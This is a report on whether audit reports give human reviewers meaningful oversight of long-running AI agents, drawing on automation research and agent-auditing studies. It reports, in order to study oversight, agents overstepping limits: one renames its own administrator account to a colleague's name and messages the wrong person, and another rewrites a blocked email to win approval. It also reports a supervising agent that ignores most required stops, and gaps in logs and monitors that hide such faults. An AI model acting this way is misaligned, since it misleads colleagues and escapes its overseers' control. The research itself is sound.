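# Can audit reports give human reviewers meaningful oversight of long-running AI agents?

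## The three parts of an audit report and what they are for

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task one action at a time. It opens a web page, runs a command or sends a message, reads what comes back, and picks the next action. People use agents for programming, office work and research, and now leave them unattended for long stretches. A human reviewer is still responsible for the result, and must understand what the agent did and decide whether to accept, correct or stop the work.

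Reading the whole record of a long run is slow at best, so developers and researchers propose giving the reviewer an audit report instead. The report has three parts: a replay bundle, which the reviewer can use to step through the work again; a risk attribution report, which identifies the steps behind a failure or a risk; and a repair suggestion. The report may be wrong about what happened, and even an accurate one may not improve the reviewer's decisions.

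### A run in which an agent renamed its own account

An agent run is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from the instruction until it produces a final result or stops. The trace is the ordered record of that run. It contains messages, tool calls (requests to a browser, a command line or another program), the results of those calls, and any reasoning text that was saved.

A short public trace illustrates this. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated software firm built for testing agents, with its own code host, file store and chat, and with colleagues whose replies come from a language model. In one task, the agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of where errors enter failed runs, reconstructs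 what an agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model did on this task.

The agent was logged in as an administrator. Its second browser action opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The company directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed one address for the repository and one for the company wiki, and ran two web searches. None of these worked. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, addressed him as Alex and asked for the repository's address. After that, it answered all 81 prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server running and the account still renamed.

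The trace has 201 events and 98 agent actions. All but about seventeen of those actions were waiting. Only two things changed outside the agent: the name on the account and the message in Mike Chen's chat.

Wang and colleagues define a task as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the required outcome, *I* the conditions that must stay true throughout, *A* the set of actions the agent may take and *B* its budget. A run is a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, … , x_T of states x, actions a and observed results o. The run completes its task if *G* holds in the last state. It complies with policy only if, in addition, every action lies in *A* and the conditions in *I* hold. This run failed on both counts, but a run can complete its task without complying with policy. If the real Alex Turner had somehow answered and the server had started, *G* would hold and a check of the end result would pass, even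 though an administrator's account would still have a colleague's name on it.

Twenty-two minutes is short compared with the tasks current models can take on. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. That figure reflects how demanding the work is, not how long the agent runs, and many runs in ordinary use are still short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

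### What each part would hold for this run

The replay bundle is the stored trace plus the inputs, files, software versions and saved states needed to step through the run or restart it. For the renamed account, that means the 201 events, the original instruction, the versions of the model and of the software that ran it, and a copy of the chat server's user directory from before the rename. The bundle also includes the settings of the simulated colleagues, which Xu and colleagues ran on one date-stamped version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a restart with a different model playing Mike Chen might go differently.

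Restarting the agent from its own saved state would not restore the account's old name or unsend the message. This limit matters more outside a benchmark. An action is irreversible if such a restoration does not undo its effects, and a payment is the standard example. This definition is broader than everyday usage because it includes the renamed account, even though an administrator who knew about the change could reverse it by hand in a minute.

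The bundle also lets a reader check the rest of the package. Xu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, got the central fact of this run wrong in their summary. In a short passage on agents that invent shortcuts, they describe the trick as renaming another user, but the released trace shows the agent renaming its own administrator account. Wang and colleagues could correct the error because the trace was public.

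The risk attribution report identifies the steps that its writer considers responsible for a failure or risk, and cites evidence from the trace. The writer may be a monitor, meaning a model or program that reads traces and reports to the reviewer. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) specifies a format for the report, designed for firms in which several agents share the work. For example, a support agent and a retention agent might each grant a customer a credit within their own limits, but the combined credits exceed the company's cap. A language model reads the record and fills in five fields: the point of contact between agents at which a company rule failed, the path from the first anomaly onward, the resulting violation, the trace steps that support these findings, and a repair plan. A program then checks that every citation points to a recorded step. A separate assessment checks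 whether the cited steps establish the claim, since a step can be in the record without supporting the claim.

For the renamed account, the report would cite the actions on the administration page, the directory listing with two Alex Turners, the header of the conversation with Mike Chen and the first of the waiting turns. Wang and colleagues trace the error back to the decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. The decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure, may be a different one. It depends on which failure the report is explaining, so the report has to state this. If the failure is the missing server, the message to Mike Chen may be the better candidate, since an agent that had renamed itself and then written to the real Alex Turner could still have got its answer. The rename is the decisive step if the failure is the unauthorised change, and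 the message then hardly matters.

A repair suggestion is a proposed change to an action, an instruction, a permission or a result that should remove the fault. Wang and colleagues indicate three for this run:

- a scope rule, fixed before the start, that bars writes to the user directory in a task that only needs to read it;
- a check, before a message goes out, that the addressee matches the person in the conversation;
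- a stall rule that calls for help after a set number of identical waiting turns.

The scope rule would have protected the directory, but the agent might still have got stuck. With the stall rule, the agent would have saved most of the 22 minutes but still renamed the account. None of the rules changes the name back, which is the one repair this run still needs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agent with any of these rules, so the benefit is their judgement. Ma and colleagues do test their repairs. One model edits the workflow and another compares the old version with the new, then the changed workflow is run and audited again.

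Names for the parts differ from system to system. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers agents that search for information, uses yet another set.

| Part | Ma and colleagues | *SearchAuditor* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | execution trace | trajectory | trajectory |
| Risk attribution report | realization certificate | critical error step and root cause | episode record |
| Repair suggestion | repair plan | repair directive | indicated control |

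The contents also differ somewhat. *SearchAuditor* takes its root causes from a fixed list of six, while the protocol of Wang and colleagues has 38 fields per run. This work does not appear to share a common standard. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compact reporting form for agent systems, called an "Auditability Card", and reports that no existing approach meets all five of its conditions for a defensible audit.

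### When oversight is meaningful

Ethical guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act, call for "effective" or "meaningful" human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the two words as synonyms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue from this that a person is effective at it if and only if they meet four conditions.

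*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer whose stop button is broken, or whose objections the organisation ignores by default, lacks it. *Epistemic access* means that the reviewer knows the relevant facts and understands them well enough to tell what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A reviewer who has the complete trace on disk but no idea what an administration page does would lack it. *Self-control* means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which a person too exhausted or bored to pay attention cannot do. *Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A project lead who needs the work accepted by this evening may not want to.

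Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Nearly everything an audit report could contribute falls under one item on their list, epistemic access. The replay bundle supplies facts, the risk attribution report helps the reviewer make sense of them, and the repair suggestion describes something the reviewer could do. But if the reviewer has no permission to edit the user directory, even the best possible report on the renamed account can only inform them of the problem, not enable them to fix it.

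Taking away people's power may also make them feel they know less. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. How knowledgeable they felt may differ from what they knew. On willingness, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers cannot keep out people with conflicting interests or ill intent, but that motivating work could make suitable intentions more likely.

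Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines their four conditions, not as a condition itself. A few seconds may be too little to understand a warning, and an override that is available for only a split second gives no real power. For long agent runs, it makes sense to count time as a separate practical condition, because audit reports are written to deal with a shortage of time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their professional work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They were experienced and worked in well-resourced firms, so reviewers elsewhere probably have less time to spare.

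### The chain from event to action

For a report to help with a fault in a run, four things must happen in order:

1. The recording software captures the event.
2. The report shows it.
3. The reviewer recognises it as a fault.
4. The reviewer acts in time.

The first two links settle whether the report is right, and the last two whether the person decides better. The chance that the whole chain holds is a product:

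P(handled) = P(recorded) × P(shown | recorded) × P(recognised | shown) × P(acted on in time | recognised)

If we assume, for illustration, that each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.66. The product can't exceed the lowest factor, however high the others are. For example, if reviewers recognise half of the faults that a report shows them, the product can't exceed one half, even with perfect attribution.

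Published studies usually examine one link and assume or omit the others. *SearchAuditor* includes only models that expose their reasoning, and only failed runs in which annotators could find and justify the critical error from the stored trace. This is a reasonable way to test attribution, but it assumes the first link holds. In Ma and colleagues' pipeline, a language model reviews the repair, so a successful repair is not evidence that a person would have spotted the fault.

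The renamed account could have gone unnoticed at any of the four points. A chat server's log might show that an administrator edited a user's account, but not which account or what changed. Nobody could tell from that log whether the agent had renamed itself or a colleague. Nian and colleagues distinguish between an action that appears in the log and one that an auditor can reconstruct from it. They also prove a small result: if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, the log cannot show whether the agent kept or broke the rule, however many events it holds.

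The trace can also be complete while the report omits the rename. For example, the report might read "no reply from Alex Turner, repository not copied", and both statements would be true.

The report may instead list the rename, and the reviewer may take it for routine account setup. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and look too little for contrary evidence, makes this more likely. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias grows where a system has mostly worked well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. A reviewer's performance at this point can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of faulty runs or outputs the reviewer rejects, and by false alarms, which are warnings or rejections where nothing was wrong. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

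The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. If the pace was even, it finished the rename roughly two minutes after the start, so a reviewer had those two minutes to prevent it. A reviewer who only wanted to cut the waiting short had most of the remaining twenty minutes. One who read a report the next morning could still change the name back, but Mike Chen would already have the message.

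## How well people have supervised earlier automated systems

Long before AI agents, psychologists and engineers studied whether plant operators, pilots on automated flight decks and, later, people taking advice from prediction software could recognise a machine's fault and act on it in time. Much of what they found is discouraging, but not all of it applies to audit reports. Most early studies were of people watching a process as it ran, while a reviewer with a replay bundle can read a run after it has ended.

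### What supervisors lose without practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the problem of supervising automation. It considers plants where automatic controllers handle normal running and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks include the hardest parts of the job, and the operator no longer gets the daily practice needed to do them well.

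An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing around the target. After a long time watching an automatic controller, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner, yet people take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge of the process also fades when people don't use it often. Classroom teaching can't replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

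Some users of AI now have the same worry about themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users, one of whom felt that their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claim more generally that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise them. Their position paper relies partly on self-reports and research in other fields. It is still unclear how quickly a reviewer of agents would lose skill.

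A supervisor also has to know what is going on. According to Bainbridge, manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over doesn't have time to do this and acts on very little information.

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts of a situation and understanding them. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness also depended on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing,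 because people take in less when they only receive results than when they produce them. The harm they describe is a delay, which is serious in a cockpit but may be tolerable in desk work.

If passivity is the cause, keeping people partly involved should help. Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored this idea in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, using a graded series of levels between fully manual and fully automatic control. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies of middle levels done by the time it was written as somewhat mixed.

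### Watching for something that rarely happens

People lose attention sooner than they lose skill. Citing vigilance studies, including Mackworth's 1950 work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely abnormalities, so alarms have to do it, and someone then has to notice when an alarm is broken. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to have them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem with modern permission prompts, called "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

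When serious faults are rare, even an alert reviewer gets little practice at spotting them. If one agent run in 100 contains a serious fault and a reviewer reads 20 runs a day, the reviewer will encounter a serious fault about once every five working days. Reviewers also can't learn from the faults they miss unless someone else finds them.

A monitor gives reviewers limited help when faults are rare, because most of its warnings can be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and a monitor flags 80% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. It will raise eight correct warnings and about fifty false ones, so a reviewer who dismisses every warning will be correct about six times out of seven.

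Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, and found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A developer who starts an agent and turns to other work is in this position.

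Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, or to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Similarly, someone reading an audit report could miss a fault that the report omits, or accept a wrong account of which step was decisive.

The word "complacency" implies blame and may be inaccurate. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that the behaviour it describes may often come from complex decision-making under uncertainty, and that it varies with the individual case, the operator's skills and the design of the aid. Telling people to be more careful addresses only the part of this behaviour that comes from carelessness.

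Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator can't verify in real time that a computer is following its rules if it takes more factors into account and decides faster than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

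### What happens when a person has the last word

Researchers have since measured how well people decide after seeing a computer's answer. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which contained 106 experiments and 370 results. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly the position of a reviewer with a report.

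To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the combinations scored *g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Against people alone they scored *g* = +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal distribution, +0.64 puts the average assisted person above about 74% of unassisted people.

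On average, people did better with AI advice than without it (the positive figure), but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (the negative figure). The negative figure is easy to misquote. Even the paper's discussion section loosely describes combinations as doing worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", which taken literally would mean that AI advice made people worse at their tasks.

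The relevant comparison for audit reports depends on what a firm is deciding. If it has already decided that a person must sign off, it is choosing between a reviewer with a report and a reviewer without one, so the positive figure applies, which is encouraging. If the firm wants to know whether the reviewer adds anything to an automatic check, the negative figure applies. Even then, accuracy may not be the only reason to keep a reviewer, since Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation.

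The averages also cover very different results. Nearly all the variation in the comparison with the better performer (97.7%) reflects real differences between experiments and not sampling error. A strong influence was who did better alone. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI beat people, adding the person made the outcome worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one study show the pattern, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy:

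| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Someone who adopted the AI's verdict on a random 78% of the hotel reviews, and trusted their own on the rest, would also score 69%, so people could have reached the hotel result without being able to tell good advice from bad. The bird result does require that ability, because choosing at random between verdicts that are right 73% and 81% of the time cannot produce 90% accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

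The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better (*g* = +0.19), but with only 34 results this effect was not reliably different from zero. Accepting or rejecting a run is a choice between options, so it belongs to the type of task where combinations did worse.

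Dividing the work differently might give better results. For example, an audit report could show which file changed and when, and the reviewer could judge whether the change was acceptable. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was *g* = +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to show whether this approach helps or hurts.

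### When an explanation helps

In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between human-AI combinations in which the AI explained its answers and those in which it did not. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. These results are discouraging for anyone designing a risk attribution report, but the researchers suspect that explanations work in some settings and not in others, and say they had too few studies to detect this.

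An explanation can easily raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. Take a yes-or-no question, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. Let *q* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

accuracy = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose 90% of the advice is right, and a persuasive explanation raises both *r* and *w* by ten percentage points. Accuracy rises by eight points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), but the share of wrong answers that people catch falls by ten points. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would call the explanation a success, even though it makes reviewers worse at finding rare, serious faults.

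The more useful kind of explanation makes checking cheap. If a check reliably reveals an error, it is worth making when

cost of the check < chance that the advice is wrong × loss from accepting wrong advice

An explanation can change this balance only if checking it takes clearly less effort than doing the task from scratch. Highlighting the suspicious words in a hotel review saves little effort, because the reader must still decide whether those words indicate a fake, which was the original task. A claim about a contract is easier to check when it comes with a clause number, because the reader can turn to the clause.

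In the case of the agent that renamed its own account, a reviewer would need only seconds to follow a pointer to the directory listing with two Alex Turners. To check a paragraph about why the agent renamed the account, the reviewer might have to go back through much of the trace. A reviewer who follows the pointer can confirm that the listing is there, but won't learn what else the report left out.

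Dissanayake and colleagues mention another approach, "cognitive forcing functions", which are design features that encourage people to think about a problem more deliberately before or while they receive AI help. For example, a reviewer might have to write down a provisional verdict before opening the risk attribution report. Writing the verdict first could reduce the anchoring bias that Mitchell and colleagues point to, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

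But thinking first takes time, which the audit report is meant to save. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse with computer aid, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

### Whether oversight rules ask for the impossible

Laws and company policies often allow a risky system on condition that a person supervises it. The policy researcher Ben Green has argued that such rules can legitimise systems that people cannot oversee. An organisation can meet the condition just by appointing someone. If that person can't detect the system's errors, the system is as risky as before but now has an approval it might not otherwise have got. A weak safeguard can then do more harm than none, because without it somebody would have had to ask whether to use the system at all.

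Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, make a related criticism of current frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, overseers are expected to stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs and override the system where necessary. They argue that such frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do this at each decision point, and leave most of the burden on users.

They recommend ways to improve oversight rather than dismissing it as hopeless. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain situation awareness, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight also suggest that it can be improved, since an organisation can check in advance whether a given person meets them. The meta-analysis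 also shows that people can sometimes do this job well, because in the bird task they improved on a machine's answers by a wide margin.

These replies narrow Green's argument. According to all of them, oversight works only under certain conditions, and someone has to check whether those conditions hold. His objection still stands where nobody has checked. Bainbridge was as strict about very fast failures, such as those in some nuclear reactors. She wrote that they need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

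Audit reports could worsen the problem Green describes, because a document full of citations looks like proof of supervision whether or not anyone has read it critically.

### What to expect from audit reports

If the older findings carry over, reviewers with a report should judge runs better on average than reviewers without one. The gain should be largest where the monitor is better than the reviewer at finding faults, because people in the meta-analysis improved most over their unaided work (*g* = +0.74) when the AI was stronger than they were. In those cases, reviewers will probably overrule some correct findings and end up less accurate than the monitor alone. Reviewers who could do the agent's task themselves should be better at spotting a wrong report. Reviewers will probably check less as they see more good runs, regardless of their instructions.

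The main difference from the control room is that a finished run no longer changes. A reviewer can stop after twenty minutes and come back, read a passage twice, or ask a colleague. They can also take fifteen minutes to get a feel for the run, as plant operators did with their process. Failing attention and slow takeover should therefore matter less for reviewers than they did for operators and pilots. This is an inference, since the takeover experiments did not include people who could replay events at their own pace.

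Some of the older problems don't depend on time. Faults are still rare, other work still competes for attention, and a reviewer who has lost their knowledge of the task won't regain it by rereading. Plant operators' one advantage was that they could see the process going wrong, which may not be visible in a finished run. In a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers were often highly confident even when they missed defects that the automatic checks had let through.

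Mitchell and colleagues doubt that reviewing an agent's work afterwards can be enough, because agents can take costly or irreversible actions. They want people to assess the work while it is under way. When problems can safely be dealt with later, being able to reread a report is an advantage if the reviewer has time to do so. A reviewer who must clear forty reports by the end of the day is under time pressure even if all the runs have already ended.

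## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

Rereading a run helps only if the record shows what happened. A plain trace is enough for reading, but a reviewer needs more to restart the agent from the middle of the run or to check that nobody has edited the trace.

### What a bundle has to hold

DDSE Foundation (2025), a software engineering organisation, publishes the Agentic Contract Model, an open specification for agent systems. Its documentation page *Replay Bundle Assembly* says that every production run should leave an archive containing the goal, the background information the agent received, the chosen plan and its alternatives, and the versions of the task definitions the agent used. The archive also contains a ledger (a running list of events, including rule checks), the prompts and responses, the random seeds and the model versions. Software then computes and signs hashes, which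 are short fingerprints of files' contents that change with even a small edit.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of bundle, which lets another reader repeat the audit's judgements without running the agent again. The audit covered 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. A language model judged whether the agent in each run had earned its score by a shortcut, such as copying a published solution. The bundle includes the judging model's prompt, its settings and every passage it read.

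| Item | DDSE Foundation | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | goal, context and prompts | task description and scoring rule |
| Versions | model, rules and task definitions | model and settings of the judge |
| Tool calls and results | ledger and task outputs | commands, results, files and addresses touched |
| File hashes | signed hashes | hashes of submitted files |
| Timestamps | not on the minimum list | where available |
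| Saved environment states | not on the minimum list | not listed |
| Approvals | policy events in the ledger | not listed |
| Scores | verification results | score and grader output |

In one run that Shao and colleagues audited, the agent had to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading it and wrote nothing. The benchmark gave the empty submission full marks. A reader might conclude from the trace alone that the agent gave up, or from the score alone that it wrote a perfect summary. The fault was in the scoring software, and a reader needs the trace, the submission and the grader's output to find it.

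Approvals and retries matter for a similar reason. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a rule, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record holds only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. Timestamps show whether the approval came before the action, and hashes tie the record to particular file contents. Shao and colleagues instruct their judge to lower its confidence when a record gives only the path of a changed file.

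Neither list includes saved states of the environment, meaning the files, databases and accounts that the agent worked on. HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a framework that checks agents' conduct on 210 test tasks, does save a snapshot of the environment before and after each run. For the agent that renamed its own account, the first snapshot would show one Alex Turner in the user directory and the second would show two. A reviewer could spot the rename by comparing the snapshots, without reading the trace, but would miss any change that the agent made and then reversed during the run.

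### Three meanings of "replay"

Developers use "replay" to mean stepping through a stored record, re-running the recorded actions to restore a state, or letting the agent continue from a restored state, and each of these can prove something different.

When a reviewer steps through a recorded run, the model makes no new decisions and the agent takes no new actions in the world. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's exchanges with anything unpredictable, such as the model, and later feeds the same answers back. In a test with six recorded failures and simulated model responses, a full replay made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions. Replay shows what the recorder captured and how the surrounding code handled it. It can't show events that the recorder missed, or how often the agent would behave this way.

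To re-run the actions, software starts from the saved initial environment and repeats the recorded tool calls without calling the model. If the resulting files match the hashes listed in the bundle, the recorded actions are enough to explain the final state. A mismatch means something else affected the result, perhaps a background process or an action missing from the trace. Developers can also load a snapshot from the step they want, using general tools for saving and restoring running programs. This is quicker, but it doesn't check the record.

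When the agent continues from a restored state, the model makes new decisions. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the environment and the agent's context (the text the model works from), then lets the agent continue with information from its earlier attempts. That information helps the agent finish the task, but it makes the new behaviour poor evidence of what the agent would have done without it.

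A single continuation also shows only what the agent can do, not what it usually does. If an agent repeats a mistake in 30% of continuations from a given step, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that five continuations will all be free of it. Reviewers would need nine continuations to bring that chance below 5%.

The main technique in Chawla and Koul's tool is to replay part of a run from the record and execute the rest live with changed code, which lets developers test a proposed fix against a recorded failure. But the record contains responses only to the calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent now opens a page it did not open before, there is no stored response to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for such unmatched calls. Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition in *RagHarnessDebugger*, a system for answering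 questions about contracts. They accept a replay of an alternative decision only if the recorded outputs cover everything that decision depends on.

### What breaks a replay

A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most providers set it to 1.0 by default, which allows plenty of variation. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the most likely option, but hosted models still vary. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a hosted service calculates differently depending on how many requests it handles together. When two options are almost equally likely, these small differences can change which one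 the model picks, and everything after it may then differ.

Storing the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices) is not always enough to reproduce a run. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, produced exactly the same output each time. But *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a seed does not guarantee the same output on either a remote service or a local one. DDSE Foundation's *Specification Overview (v0.5)* promises "deterministic or near-deterministic reproduction", which is realistic for stepping through a stored run but much less so for sending the same prompts to a hosted model again. When DDSE Foundation released this version, its suite for testing whether a system meets the specification was still on the roadmap.

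*Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the replayed actions match the original ones, but does not guarantee an exact repeat. A long run is unlikely to repeat in full even when the match rate is high. If each of the 98 actions in the renamed-account run had a 99% chance of matching, independently of the others, the whole run would match only about 37% of the time.

Web pages, prices and inboxes also change between the run and the replay. Stored responses keep these changes from affecting the replay, and so do simulated services if someone resets them between attempts.

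Memory is easier to overlook. Some agents keep notes from one run to the next, and an agent may have skipped a check because it was following a note from last month. If the bundle lacks that note, a restarted agent may carry out the check, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the agent had skipped it by chance in the original run.

Irreversible actions cause a different problem. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's state (its context and what it has learned) from the state of the outside world. Developers can restore the agent's state from a copy, but whether they can restore the world depends on what the agent did. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and a refund can compensate for a payment. The paper calls an action irreversible only if no compensation exists or compensation costs too much, so it would not count a refundable payment, which is irreversible under the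 broader definition given earlier.

A reviewer who finds that an agent deleted a file needs to know whether anyone can still recover it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that today's tool labels do not directly state which action reverses a call, who has the authority to restore things, what compensation costs or how long the old data remain available. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

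### How a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can itself cause damage. If an agent pays a bill and developers then restore it to a point before the payment, the agent has no memory of paying, so it may pay again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a coding agent and simulated services, including a bank. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent repeated an action it had already completed. It did so in none of the ten trials without one. Banks and other services can catch duplicate requests, but only if the repeated request is identical to the original. A restored language model writes its request afresh, so the service treats it as new.

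Ten trials with one model do not show how often such problems occur in real systems. But Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with side effects for all of them, including repeated charges and emails sent twice. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied the related problem of whether to resend a tool call after a fault. Automatic retries lowered the rate at which actions took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. The rate reached 99% when a guard attached a key to every request that changed something. A key is a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. This result fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation, since a key that the model makes up can change whenever the model rewrites the request. To protect against restores as well, the guard would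 presumably have to store its keys where a restore does not reset them.

Reviewers who want to continue a run should therefore use copies or simulated services. Zheng and colleagues also propose, but have not yet built, a log of irreversible actions kept outside the agent. If a restored agent tried to repeat a completed action, the software would return the stored response instead of carrying out the action again.

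### Who writes the record

In the renamed-account run, the agent reported only that it was waiting, while the chat server's user directory showed the rename.

Liu and colleagues designed HarnessAudit around this difference. It takes its evidence from channels that the agents can neither manipulate nor anticipate. Software outside the agents logs each tool call, each access to a file or record and each message between agents, and the rules for judging the run stay hidden until it ends. From these logs, Liu and colleagues found that agents could complete a task while doing things they were not allowed to do, and that violations accumulated as runs grew longer. The tasks rely heavily on simulated services, where researchers can log everything. A firm whose agents use other companies' websites can log what its agents send and receive, but not what happens inside those companies' systems.

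In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a setup in which the agent kept the log. In nine projects or parts of projects, ranging from a Fortran program to books, a coding agent handed out tasks to other agents. After each batch, it compared the files with an earlier inventory, decided whether anything had changed without permission, and recorded its verdict. It flagged 11 of 247 checks. Its instructions required it to stop work after each flag, but it stopped only four times.

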